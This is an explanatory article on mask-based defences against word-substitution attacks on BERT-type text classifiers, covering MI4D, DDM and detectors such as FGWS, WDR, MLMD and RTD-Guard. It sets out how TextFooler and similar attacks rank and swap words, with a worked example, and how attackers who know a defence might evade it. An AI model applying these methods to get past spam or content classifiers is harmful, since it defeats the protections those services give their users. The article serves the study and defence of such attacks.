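# Mask-based defences against word-substitution attacks on text classifiers, and how they fare against attackers who know the defence

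## How word-substitution attacks work and what a mask token is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a few fixed categories, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Many classifiers change their answer when someone swaps a few words for near-synonyms, even though a human reader would see no real change in meaning. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a sentiment classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but labelled it negative with 100% confidence when "Spotless" replaced "Perfect". A word-substitution attack is an automatic search for swaps like this one, and the classifier under attack is called the victim model.

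One family of defences uses a blank symbol, [MASK], which some language models learn to fill in during pretraining. Some of these defences insert blanks into the training texts. Others replace suspicious words with blanks before classification, or place blanks at random in many copies of a text and combine the predictions. Published results often show large gains, but judging how much of the gain would survive an attacker who knows the defence requires some understanding of the classifier, the attacks and the tests.

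### A classifier built on BERT

Most of the work on these defences uses BERT, a language model from Google, or one of its close relatives. As Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) explain in *BERT*, the model first splits a text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. A special token, [CLS], goes at the start of every text. The model then gives each token an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (768 of them in the smaller version of BERT), and adds numbers for the token's position and the sentence it belongs to. Twelve layers update each token's list using all the other tokens on both sides. The final list at the [CLS] position serves as a summary of the whole text.

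Developers turn this into a classifier by adding one layer, which has a table of weights, W, with one row per label. The layer multiplies the [CLS] summary, C, by these weights and converts the results into scores that add up to one, written as softmax(CWᵀ). The model predicts the label with the highest score. Developers then train the whole model on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning.

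Before fine-tuning, the model is pretrained on about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and Wikipedia, mainly by filling in blanks. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to predict the original tokens from the words on either side. The program replaces 80% of the picked tokens with [MASK] and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged, so about 12% of all tokens in pretraining are blanks. Devlin and colleagues chose this split because [MASK] never appears in fine-tuning, and they wanted to reduce the mismatch between the two stages. The mismatch also matters for defences that use [MASK]. The model has learned that [MASK] stands for a missing word, but an ordinary fine-tuned classifier has not been trained to label text that contains it.

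BERT is old by the field's standards, but classifiers of this type are still used where decisions must be fast and take little compute. Guides such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) usually give spam flagging as the example.

### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack that most defences have to face. The attacker submits texts to the victim model and reads the scores, without needing access to the model's internals. Each submission counts as one query.

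First the attacker measures how much each word matters. The importance of a word w in a text x with correct label y is the drop in the score for y when w goes missing:

I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w)

If deleting the word changes the label, the formula adds the rise in the new label's score, which ranks the word higher. The attacker sorts the words by importance and removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the list, since replacing them tends to break the grammar.

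Then, starting with the most important word, the attacker looks for substitutes. Candidates come from the 50 nearest words in a set of word vectors built for finding synonyms, and their similarity to the original word must be above 0.7, where 1 is the maximum. A candidate must also be the same part of speech, and the new sentence must be close enough in meaning to the original, as measured by a separate program that compares whole sentences. If any of the remaining candidates flips the label, the attacker takes the one that keeps the sentence most similar and stops. Otherwise the attacker keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves to the next word. The attack fails if no words are left to try and the label hasn't flipped.

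Suppose the victim model gives the review "A touching film with wonderful acting" a positive score of 0.96. All the scores in this example are invented.

| Word deleted | Positive score without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| touching | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| film | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| with | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| wonderful | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| acting | 0.93 | 0.03 |

The attacker starts with "wonderful". Suppose the synonym list contains "marvellous", "terrific", "fantastic", "wondrous" and "wonder". The part-of-speech check removes "wonder" because it is a noun. The other four give positive scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.93 and 0.62. None is below 0.5, so the label stays positive. The attacker keeps "wondrous", which gives the lowest score, and moves on to "touching". The substitute "affecting" gives 0.57, "poignant" 0.38 and "moving" 0.44, so the last two both flip the label. "Poignant" lowers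 the score more, but TextFooler chooses "moving" if it keeps the sentence closer to the original. The result is then "A moving film with wondrous acting", which the model labels negative. The attack took 14 queries: one for the original, six for the deletions and seven for the substitutes.

Jin and colleagues used this method to attack a BERT classifier on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that average 215 words, and accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with changes to about 6% of the words. On single-sentence reviews it fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, though the attack had to change about 17% of the words. When the researchers changed the same share of words in the single-sentence reviews but picked them at random, accuracy only fell to 68.3%. Most of the attack's strength therefore comes from the ranking step, which uses the victim model's scores to choose which words to change.

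The altered texts mostly keep their meaning. Human judges gave the original and altered versions of single-sentence reviews the same label 92% of the time (these texts were made to fool an older type of network, not BERT). But the synonym list doesn't distinguish between senses of a word, so some attacks that count as successful simply damage the sentence. One altered sentence had a man "testify" ransom money to another, where the original had him show it.

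### Other attacks, and what an attacker can see

Morris and colleagues divide every attack of this kind into a goal, a set of constraints, a way of proposing changes and a search method. The attacks that recur in the literature on mask-based defences share TextFooler's goal and, broadly, its search method, but differ in the changes they propose.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) measures each word's importance by replacing it with [MASK] instead of deleting it, and takes substitutes from BERT's predictions for that position. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 11.4% with 454 queries per review, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler.

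*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduces PWWS, which takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet and also swaps names for other names of the same kind. PWWS orders the replacements by both how much the original word matters and how far its best substitute moves the score.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) combines word swaps with misspellings. For each important word, it tries five changes and keeps the one that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Four of the changes alter the letters ("foolish" becomes "f oolish" or "fo0lish"), and the fifth swaps in a similar word.

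DeepWordBug (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018, *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*) swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts characters so that an important word is no longer in the model's dictionary. BERT usually splits a misspelt word into unfamiliar fragments, which has a similar effect. Defence papers often include DeepWordBug, although it is not strictly a word-substitution attack.

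These attacks date from 2018 to 2020. *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presents one of the most recent mask-based defences, lists several newer attacks that aim at more fluent text. The older attacks are still the standard tests, partly because they are convenient. Wang and Lin (2025) used TextFooler and TextBugger to compare defences in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, and noted that the TextAttack software library offered no attack developed after 2020.

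All of them assume some level of access to the victim model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights. Ranking the words then takes little computation, because the attacker can compute directly how sensitive the score is to each word. TextBugger has a version that does this. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only send texts and see what the model returns. TextFooler needs scores, which many commercial services do return, as Li, Ji and colleagues found when they attacked several. If a service returns only the label, the ranking in the example above fails, because all six deletions leave the review "positive" and the attacker learns nothing about which word to change. Attacks that work from labels alone exist, but they are harder to carry out.

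An attacker who sees only the model's scores may still have read the paper that describes the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide written mainly with image classifiers in mind, argues that defenders should always assume the attacker knows the defence. Security engineers have long held that a system should stay safe even if everything about it is public except a replaceable secret, such as a key. A defence that draws fresh random numbers for each text can reasonably rely on keeping those numbers secret, but not on keeping the method secret.

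### Four measures

Papers on these defences report much the same four quantities, under varying names. Suppose a test set holds 200 texts and the victim model classifies 180 of them correctly. Its *clean accuracy* is 90%. The attacker leaves the 20 misclassified texts alone, since there is nothing to overturn, and attacks the other 180. Suppose 135 of those attacks succeed. The *attack success rate* is 135 out of 180, or 75%. The model still gets 45 texts right, and its *accuracy under attack* is 45 out of 200, or 22.5%. The three figures hang together:

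accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

If the 180 attacks needed 57,600 queries in total, the *number of queries* is 320 per text. A higher number means the model takes more effort to attack. Papers differ on whether they average over all attempts or only the successful ones, so query counts from different papers may not be comparable.

For a real case, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, ran TextFooler against an undefended BERT on AG News, a set of short news items in four topics. Clean accuracy was 94.5%, accuracy under attack 19.1%, the attack success rate 79.6% and the number of queries 317. (The formula would give a success rate of 79.8%. The small gap arises because they measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and the rest on 1,000 texts.)

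A low attack success rate is not very informative without the clean accuracy. If a model classifies 60% of the unaltered texts correctly and the attack succeeds on half of those, its accuracy under attack is only 30%.

### Three grades of test

None of these measures shows which model the attacker targeted, and the same defence can look excellent or useless depending on the target.

In a *fixed-text test*, researchers attack a model once, usually an undefended one, save the altered texts, and run the defended model on them. This takes little computation and lets everybody use the same texts, but the attack tailored those texts to one particular model. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, measured the effect of this using only undefended models. They attacked a BERT classifier on IMDB with TextFooler, which reduced its accuracy to 3.5%, and saved the texts.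 Then they fine-tuned BERT twice more on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. On the saved texts, the two new models scored about 76% and 77%. When the researchers ran TextFooler afresh against each new model, the scores were 2.5% and 1.6%.

So a change of random seed can add more than 70 points in a fixed-text test and nothing against a fresh attack. This fits an earlier result. When Jin and colleagues passed altered IMDB reviews between different types of model, the second model classified between 75% and 90% of them correctly. A fixed-text test does match one real situation, in which an attacker can't query the defended system and prepares texts on their own model. But it provides almost no evidence that a defence works unless the paper also shows how an undefended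 model with a new seed does on the same texts. It isn't always clear which kind of test a paper used, and Si and colleagues had to email some authors to find out.

A *re-run attack* fixes this problem. Researchers run a standard attack from scratch against the defended model, so that every importance score and trial substitution goes through the defence. Si and colleagues call this "targeted" evaluation and urge everyone to adopt it. However, the attack is not adapted to the defence. TextFooler still deletes one word at a time and relies on the resulting scores, even if the defence has made them misleading. If the attack fails, the model may have become robust, or the search may simply have missed many harmful substitutions that remain. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers tuned the existing attacks against existing models, so these attacks may well fail against something new,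 and we would learn little about it from that failure.

An attacker designs an *adaptive attack* after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works to target its weak points. The attacker is limited only by the agreed setting, such as which words may change and what the attacker can see. This follows the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, which says that anyone proposing a defence must attempt such an attack.

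*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports another case from image classification that shows how much the strength of the test can matter. The defence blends each incoming picture with others before classifying it. Without the defence, the underlying model kept 42.5% accuracy under attack. With it, accuracy was 63.4% against an attack that ignored the defence and roughly 57% against an earlier adaptive attack. When the evaluators built the complete blending step into their own attack, accuracy dropped to 43.9%, almost the same as with no defence. The strength of an adaptive attack thus depends on the effort put into it, and surviving a weak one proves little. The form of a strong attack on a mask-based defence depends on the defence ("Attackers who know the defence").

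### Blanking a word out

Mask-based defences hide substituted words from the classifier. In "A moving film with wondrous acting", the substitutes "moving" and "wondrous" push the hypothetical classifier to the wrong label. If the defence replaces both with [MASK], the classifier receives "A [MASK] film with [MASK] acting", and the substitutes can no longer mislead it. The defender does not need to know the original words or which list of synonyms the attacker used.

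But masking a word also removes the information it gave the classifier, and the attacker chose those two positions because they held the words that mattered most to the label. Without them, the rest of the review could be either praise or complaint, and the classifier can only guess. The same loss occurs in unaltered texts whenever the defence mistakes a word for a planted one. In a review of 215 words, where TextFooler changes about 13, the remaining words probably still make the reviewer's opinion clear, but in a review of six words they may not indicate it at all.

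## Training with inserted mask tokens

Ordinary fine-tuning does not expose a classifier to [MASK], so some defences insert masks into the training texts. *[MASK] Insertion for anti-adversarial attacks* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced MI4D, which adds a row of masks to the start of every text, both in training and at inference, and keeps all the words. Defensive Dual Masking (DDM), by Yang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on MI4D, keeps this training step, but at inference it replaces suspicious words with masks and inserts none.

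### The training step

Let |x| be the number of tokens in a training text and b the mask budget. The number of masks is

M = ⌈b × |x|⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The masks go directly after [CLS], so the model receives

[CLS] [MASK]₁ … [MASK]_M x₁ … x_|x|

followed by a marker that ends the text. With 20 tokens and a budget of 20%, M is 4, and the input grows from 22 tokens to 26 if we count [CLS] and the end marker. With 21 tokens the product is 4.2, so M is 5.

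The rest is ordinary fine-tuning, with the same labels, architecture and loss (the measure of error that training reduces). The developer trains only on the masked versions, so the number of training texts doesn't grow.

DDM also sets BERT's position embeddings to zero for the masks, so all the masks in a text enter the model as identical vectors. Each layer treats identical inputs identically, so the masks stay the same up to the last layer, apart from some random noise during training. Four masks therefore act like a single mask with four times the weight.

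The budget is a little uncertain. Yang and colleagues give it as 20% in their journal article but 30% in their 2024 preprint. The scores against all four attacks on MR, a set of single-sentence film reviews, are identical in both versions. At 30%, the 20-token text would get six masks.

Longer inputs take more computation. On AG News, one pass through the training data took 613 seconds with the masks and 552 without, about 11% longer, and required 18% more arithmetic operations. The extra time was also about 11% on SST2, another set of film-review sentences, and about 14% on both MR and IMDB. These increases are small for a defence. Adversarial training, which generates attacks during training and teaches the model to resist them, takes five to ten times as much computation as standard training, according to *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (Raman, Maini and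 colleagues, 2023).

### Inserting, replacing and refilling

Developers can also train a classifier on text in which some words have been replaced with masks, either leaving the masks in place or having a language model fill them. The review "A touching film with wonderful acting" has six words, so a budget of 20% allows two masks. The refilled words below are invented.

| Method | Possible training text, labelled positive |
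|---|---|
| Insertion | [MASK] [MASK] A touching film with wonderful acting |
| Replacing | A [MASK] film with [MASK] acting |
| Replacing and refilling | A short film with terrible acting |

Replacing words with masks can remove every word that supports the label, so the model may have to learn "positive" from a sentence that expresses no opinion. Refilling the masks can be worse, because the new words may contradict the label. Insertion avoids both problems, but it does not train the model on sentences with missing words, which it will receive when DDM is in use.

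### MI4D's argument from geometry

Hu and colleagues justify insertion by pointing to how BERT-type models combine tokens. At each layer, an attention step updates every token with a weighted average of the numbers representing all the tokens in the text, using weights that are never negative and add up to one. If each token is a point in space, a weighted average of two points lies on the line between them, and a weighted average of three lies inside the triangle they form. The region containing all possible averages is called the convex hull.

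When an attacker swaps a word, one of the points moves and the hull changes shape. Hu and colleagues assume that the chance of a correct answer equals the share of the original hull that the new one still covers:

P(successful defence) = Vol(altered hull ∩ clean hull) / Vol(clean hull)

Replacing a word with a mask removes a point, so the altered hull either shrinks or stays the same, while inserting masks removes no points. Hu and colleagues conclude from this that insertion must do at least as well as RanMASK, an earlier defence that masks random words in several copies of a text and takes a majority vote.

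The proof has a gap in its treatment of the vote. It takes the chance that at least one copy succeeds to be no higher than the best single copy's chance, which is false in general. If three independent copies each had a 60% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 65% of the time.

The main assumption is also doubtful. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct link between the hull and the model's prediction, and one of their experiments is evidence against the assumption. They masked exactly the words that the attacker had changed, which is possible only in an experiment, and this worked better than insertion on all three datasets. But masking those words removes points from the hull, so by their formula it could not have beaten insertion. DDM relies on an argument about distances instead of volumes ("Replacing suspicious words with masks before classification").

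Two of the argument's predictions held up, as neither the position nor the number of masks made much difference to MI4D. Under TextFooler, accuracy on SST2 was 36.3% with the masks at the front, 36.4% with them at random places and 38.8% with them at the end. It also stayed fairly stable for mask budgets from 10% to 90%.

### What training alone buys

MI4D did well by the standards of 2023. Hu and colleagues tested it on RoBERTa, a version of BERT with improved pretraining, using a budget of 30%. Averaged over three datasets, accuracy under TextFooler was 53.1%, compared with 49.9% for the best of six rival defences and 7.2% for the undefended model. They also ran versions with masks at only one of the two stages:

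| Masks inserted (MI4D, RoBERTa) | SST2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.4 | 15.8 | 0.5 |
| In training only | 6.1 | 11.2 | 22.7 |
| In use only | 31.8 | 52.0 | 44.2 |
| In both | 36.4 | 66.7 | 56.2 |

*Accuracy under TextFooler, in %.*

Except on IMDB, most of the gain came from inserting masks at inference, even when the model had never been fine-tuned with them. Training with masks but not inserting them at inference did almost nothing on SST2 and made results worse on AG News.

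Yang and colleagues ran a larger comparison, this time with BERT and a budget of 20%. They combined six treatments of the training texts with the same six treatments of texts in use, and reported the accuracy for all 36 combinations in a grid. The grid's caption wrongly assigns the training strategies to the columns. They are in the rows: the score of 63.3% for the full DDM method on SST2 is in the row for insertion and the column for replacing. A reader who trusted the caption would take the effect of inserting masks in training alone to be 38.9%, when it is 30.4%.

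The next table shows the results with no masks in use, so any gain comes from training. Replacing and refilling each have two versions, one that picks words at random and one that picks the words rarest in the training data.

| Training texts (DDM grid, BERT) | SST2 | AG News | IMDB | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.6 | 19.1 | 10.3 | 6.5 |
| Rare words replaced | 26.2 | 38.1 | 28.4 | 24.7 |
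| Random words replaced | 23.2 | 34.0 | 22.3 | 20.4 |
| Rare words refilled | 25.2 | 37.7 | 29.9 | 25.2 |
| Random words refilled | 21.9 | 35.8 | 20.2 | 17.2 |
| Masks inserted | 30.4 | 38.8 | 31.9 | 27.9 |

*Accuracy under TextFooler, in %, with no masking in use.*

Insertion ranks first on all four datasets and in 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset and attack, but its lead is often small. On AG News it leads by 0.7 points, which is less than the standard deviation of the full method's score between runs (1.7 points). Using any kind of masking in training has a larger effect, adding at least about 10 points.

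That is hard to reconcile with the MI4D results, where training alone raised SST2 from 5.4% to only 6.1%. The two studies differ in the model, the budget, the learning rate and how long training continued without improvement, and only the DDM article mentions zeroed position embeddings. No experiment in either study isolates the cause. The type of test may also matter. Yang and colleagues evaluated on texts "that were successfully attacked", which could mean saved texts made against an undefended model. If so, some of the gain might come from retraining alone, since even a model retrained with only a new random seed can classify many saved texts correctly ("What the reported tests show and how far they can be compared").

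Training with inserted mask tokens helps more clearly when the model also masks words at inference. An ordinary fine-tuned model that uses DDM's rule for replacing rare words reaches 41.7% accuracy on SST2. Adding mask insertion during training raises this to 63.3%, a gain of about 22 points. The gains are 36 points on AG News, 33 on IMDB and 17 on MR.

### Why insertion might help

Surprisingly, training with inserted masks works better than training on sentences with rare words replaced by masks, even though DDM gives the model the latter in use. The model trained with replacement scores 59.2% on SST2 and 67.5% on AG News, while the model trained with insertion scores 63.3% and 82.3%.

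Yang and colleagues explain this result by saying that insertion gives better training texts, because it keeps the whole sentence and so lets the model learn from all the evidence for each label. This plausibly explains why inserting masks works better than replacing words with them, but not why it works better than ordinary fine-tuning, which also keeps the whole sentence. To explain the advantage over fine-tuning, they suggest that masks act as noise and get the model used to incomplete text. But inserting masks removes no words, and the training loss doesn't require the model to fill any in.

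A simpler possibility is that the model learns to ignore masks. Every training text contains them, so they are of little use for predicting the label, although their number does depend on the text's length. If the model ignores masks, later replacing a substituted word with one would remove that word's influence without adding any from the mask.

The zeroed position embeddings would help here. BERT normally adds different position numbers to a mask in the middle of a sentence and one at the front. DDM adds none to either, so a mask that replaces the ninth word gives the model exactly the same input numbers as one inserted after [CLS]. The model has therefore been fine-tuned on that mask, though never on a sentence with a missing word. Yang and colleagues varied the model, detector, masking strategy, budget and symbol, but did not test DDM with ordinary position embeddings, which would show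 how much the zeroing matters.

Results with other symbols also fit this account. Hu and colleagues inserted [PAD], a filler normally used to bring short texts up to a common length, and got the same accuracy on SST2 under TextFooler as with [MASK], 36.4%. When Yang and colleagues used [PAD] throughout DDM, accuracy was 60.9% on SST2, compared with 63.3% for [MASK], and 85.7% on AG News, compared with 82.3%. The defence apparently doesn't need a symbol that the model learned to fill in.

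That weakens explanations based on what BERT-type models learn about [MASK] in pretraining, though there is some evidence for them. In *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) found that RoBERTa reserves some of its internal dimensions for [MASK], leaving them unused when a text contains only real words. Inserting masks might bring those dimensions back into use, but Meng and colleagues did not test whether this affects robustness.

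Raman and colleagues did test robustness, but their method uses the mask differently. They add a prompt such as "This movie is [MASK]" to the text and read the label from the word the model predicts there. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, this raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 28.2% to 42.9%. The advantage disappeared without pretraining, so keeping fine-tuning close to pretraining seems to help. However, reading the answer word at [CLS] instead of at the mask gave 36.5%, about the same as the 35.9% from a single prompt with a mask. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding a new, randomly initialised output layer, which DDM still has.

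Another candidate explanation is regularisation, which is any change to training that stops a model relying too heavily on details of its training texts. Xu, Bowen and Taheri (2025), in *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification*, replaced random training tokens with masks and usually got small improvements on unaltered texts. For the language model TinyLlama, a sentiment score with a maximum of 1 rose from 0.520 to 0.532 when they masked 10% of tokens, but fell to 0.431 at 50%. They attribute the improvement to averaging over many differently masked versions of the data. This explanation doesn't easily apply to DDM, because its inserted masks are the same on every pass. Xu and colleagues also didn't test their method against attacks.

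The DDM grid shows no advantage for refilling masked words over leaving them masked, although work on pretraining also gives some reason to expect one. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), replacing 15% of tokens with random ones regularised a model better than masking them, probably because the model had to work out which words were wrong. That result may not apply to refilling, because a language model's guesses are much less disruptive than random tokens.

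None of these accounts explains why it helps to insert masks only during training. Learning to disregard masks should help only when the input contains them, and after such training the unmasked text is the unfamiliar kind. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) trains extra tokens to counter attacks on an image model. It adds secret tokens to the model's input and adjusts them until attacked images produce nearly the same internal features as clean ones. But those tokens have to be present in use, and DDM does not train its masks against attacks.

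Training with inserted masks also doesn't make a model better at handling masked words in general. When Yang and colleagues masked random words at inference, the model trained with insertion scored 42.8% on SST2, compared with 52.7% for a model trained on refilled rare words. On AG News it scored 60.7%, compared with 64.6% for a model trained with rare words replaced. The large gains appear when the defence masks rare words at inference, so they depend heavily on how it chooses which words to mask.

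## Deciding which words are suspicious

A defence that masks suspicious words must score each word's suspiciousness from the altered text alone, because it never receives the original. Each score therefore relies on the assumption that substituted words are rarer than ordinary words, that they influence the prediction more, or that they fit their surroundings less well.

Researchers designed most of these scores to detect attacked texts, so that a service could reject the whole text. DDM instead uses them to rank the tokens of every incoming text, and masks the top 20% whether or not anyone has altered the text. A score can be good enough to detect an attacked text and still rank many ordinary words above the substituted ones.

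### Rare words

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, compared the words that attacks remove with the words they put in. For each word w, they calculated φ(w), the natural logarithm of its number of occurrences in the classifier's training texts. When PWWS attacked a RoBERTa classifier on IMDB, φ averaged 6.9 for the replaced words and 4.4 for their substitutes, or about 990 and 80 occurrences. On SST2 the averages were 4.8 and 2.9, or about 120 and 18.

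Part of this gap comes from substitutes that never occur in the training texts. Without them, the gap is still 0.9 standard deviations on IMDB but shrinks to 0.4 on SST2, so the two groups overlap heavily there.

Their detector, FGWS, takes every word whose φ is below a threshold and swaps it for its most frequent near-synonym, provided that the synonym is more common. If X is the incoming text, X′ the text after the swaps and y the label the classifier gives X, FGWS raises the alarm when

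f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ

that is, when the swaps lower the confidence in y by more than γ. With γ set to allow false alarms on about 10% of unaltered texts, FGWS caught 76.4% of successful PWWS attacks on IMDB and 65.6% on SST2.

DDM uses only the word counts, without the synonyms or the confidence test. Suppose an attacker has changed "A touching heist film with wonderful acting" to "A moving heist film with wondrous acting". The text has seven words, and 20% of seven is 1.4, which DDM rounds up, so it masks two words. The counts below are invented.

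| Word | Occurrences in training | φ | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22,000 | 10.0 | no |
| moving | 245 | 5.5 | no |
| heist | 12 | 2.5 | yes |
| film | 4,900 | 8.5 | no |
| with | 8,100 | 9.0 | no |
| wondrous | 7 | 1.9 | yes |
| acting | 400 | 6.0 | no |

The classifier receives "A moving [MASK] film with [MASK] acting". One mask hides a substituted word, and the other hides "heist", which is rare but not a substitute. The second substitute, "moving", stays because it is common. DDM also masks two words in the unaltered review. If "touching" occurs 150 times in the training data and "wonderful" 330 times, those words are "heist" and "touching", so the review loses one of the two words that express its opinion.

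FGWS makes both kinds of mistake on real texts. In an unaltered SST2 sentence about "a tony hawk skating video", it changed "tony hawk" to "kevin pitch" and also replaced "jersey", "shore" and "techno". These changes flipped the prediction from negative to positive, which set off a false alarm. In another sentence, PWWS had replaced "magic", "hard" and "resist" with "deception", "laborious" and "hold". FGWS left all three substitutes in place and changed only "unmistakable", which the reviewer had written.

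The score also depends on where the attacker gets substitutes. The BAE attack takes them from BERT's predictions and tends to pick words that suit the context, which are often common. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) reports that FGWS caught only 50.2% of BAE's attacked texts on IMDB and 18.5% on MR. An attacker who knows about the word counts could also choose common substitutes on purpose (see "Attackers who know the defence").

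### Influential words

Mosca and colleagues proposed a different score, the word-level differential reaction (WDR). It applies much the same test that TextFooler uses to rank words, but to the text the defender receives. The defender replaces one word at a time with a token that stands for an unknown word and runs the classifier again. If y* is the label the classifier gave the full text, the score of word x_i is

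WDR(x_i) = f(x without x_i)_y* − the highest score of any other label

Here f gives the classifier's scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. A negative value means that removing the word changes the label, so the words with the lowest values are the most suspicious. This assumes that substituted words are unusually influential, since the attacker chose them to change the prediction and stopped as soon as it changed.

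In one example from Mosca and colleagues, an attacker changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly" in a negative film review, and the classifier then labelled it positive.

| Word removed from the altered review | WDR |
|---|---|
| None | 4.02 |
| tough | −3.64 |
| silly | −2.75 |
| absolutely | 0.79 |
| realized | 2.43 |

Removing either substitute restores the correct label. The ordinary word "absolutely" also has a large effect, though not large enough to change the label.

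Mosca and colleagues detect attacks by sorting a text's WDR values and passing them to a second classifier, trained on 3,000 examples, half of them attacked. When trained only on PWWS attacks on IMDB, this classifier caught 97.3% of TextFooler attacks and 96.3% of BAE attacks on the same dataset. So it doesn't share FGWS's weakness against substitutes that are common words.

It typically errs by flagging the words that carry the meaning. In the unaltered review, removing "worst" cuts the margin from 6.89 to 3.43, far more than removing any other word in the example. The label stays negative, so there is no alarm, but a defence that always masks the top 20% of words would mask "worst" first. Short texts are the hardest because only one or two words may decide the label. On MR, the detector still caught 85.1% of PWWS attacks, but its F1 score, which combines recall and precision and has a maximum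 of 100, was 74.1, compared with 92.1 on IMDB. Gradient-based scores have the same problem ("Masking by gradient, and masking then refilling").

WDR is also slow, as it needs an extra run of the classifier for every word.

### Letting a language model replace each word

MLMD, from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, also changes one word at a time, but it puts a plausible word in the gap. The defender masks a word, asks RoBERTa for its three best guesses, and classifies the three resulting texts. After doing this for all n words, the defender computes

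S = (number of refilled texts that keep the original label) / 3n

Unaltered texts mostly score close to 1, because a plausible replacement for one word rarely changes the label. Attacked texts score lower. Zhang and colleagues assume that attacks move a text away from normal language and that a masked language model moves it back.

This formula gives one score for the whole text, but DDM needs a score for each word. Yang and colleagues say only that they use MLMD to find tokens that cause a large change. The obvious way to score a word is to count how often refilling it changes the label.

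MLMD is closely related to WDR, and one experiment measured how much its refilling step adds. On AG News with a BERT classifier, Zhang and colleagues detected TextFooler attacks with 98.3% accuracy using refilled words and 96.1% using masks alone. For DeepWordBug the figures were 93.8% and 89.3%. Refilling therefore adds a few points, but most of the signal comes from removing the word, so both methods mainly measure how much each word influences the classifier's output.

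They also have trouble with the same texts. Accuracy against TextFooler fell to 90.1% on SST2, where refilling one ordinary word can easily reverse the opinion. For example, both "great" and "terrible" are plausible in "A [MASK] film". A text of 43 words, the average on AG News, requires 43 runs of the language model and 129 extra runs of the classifier, which is more computation than WDR needs.

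### Unexpected words

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, March 2026) finds suspicious words without consulting the classifier. It uses the discriminator from ELECTRA, a pretrained model. During ELECTRA's pretraining, a generator fills in masked tokens (typically 15% of the text) with plausible guesses, and the discriminator learns to tell whether each token in the text is original or a replacement. Word-substitution attacks also replace words with plausible alternatives, so RTD-Guard uses the discriminator without further training. It assumes that substituted words are unexpected in their context.

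The procedure has four stages:

1. The discriminator gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. The defence masks the k tokens with the highest probabilities. Zhu and colleagues set k to 5.
3. The classifier labels the incoming text x and the masked text x^m. If c is the label it gives x, the detection score is S = (f(x)_c − f(x^m)_c)².
4. The defence raises the alarm if S is above 0.09, which means that the confidence in c has changed by more than 0.3.

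In one AG News item, an attacker changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", which switched the classifier's label from science and technology to world news, with a confidence of 0.54. RTD-Guard masked "hoax", "battalion" and the first half of "leiter", along with the ordinary word "chief" earlier in the text. The classifier then returned to science and technology with a confidence of 0.96. Its confidence in world news was therefore at most 0.04, so S was at least 0.25.

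The defence can work without finding every substitute. In a sports item with eleven substituted words, the five masks covered all or part of five of them. The other six, including "decorating" for "medal", stayed in the text, yet the classifier changed its label from science and technology back to sports with a confidence of 0.98. Attackers usually stop once the label flips, so removing some of their changes is often enough to undo the attack.

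Zhu and colleagues tested seven detectors against four attacks on AG News, IMDB and a set of restaurant reviews. RTD-Guard had the best or joint best results in 11 of the 12 combinations of attack and dataset. The table gives some of the detection rates when each detector is set to wrongly flag 10% of unaltered texts.

| Detector | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BAE | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BAE |
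|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 82.4 | 65.0 | 84.6 | 62.1 |
| WDR | 96.5 | 91.4 | 97.6 | 95.9 |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 98.0 |

*Attacked texts detected, in %.*

RTD-Guard beats WDR by only about a point against TextFooler, but it is much faster because it runs the classifier just twice, however long the text is. On 2,444 news items it took 35 seconds, compared with 384 for WDR, 78 for FGWS and 9 for the classifier alone. With a discriminator of 14 million parameters instead of 335 million, it still caught 96.1% of TextFooler attacks on AG News, but only 90.9% of BAE attacks.

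Finding the suspicious words matters more than what the defence then does to them. On AG News, detection rates were similar whether the defence masked the words, deleted them or had a language model refill them.

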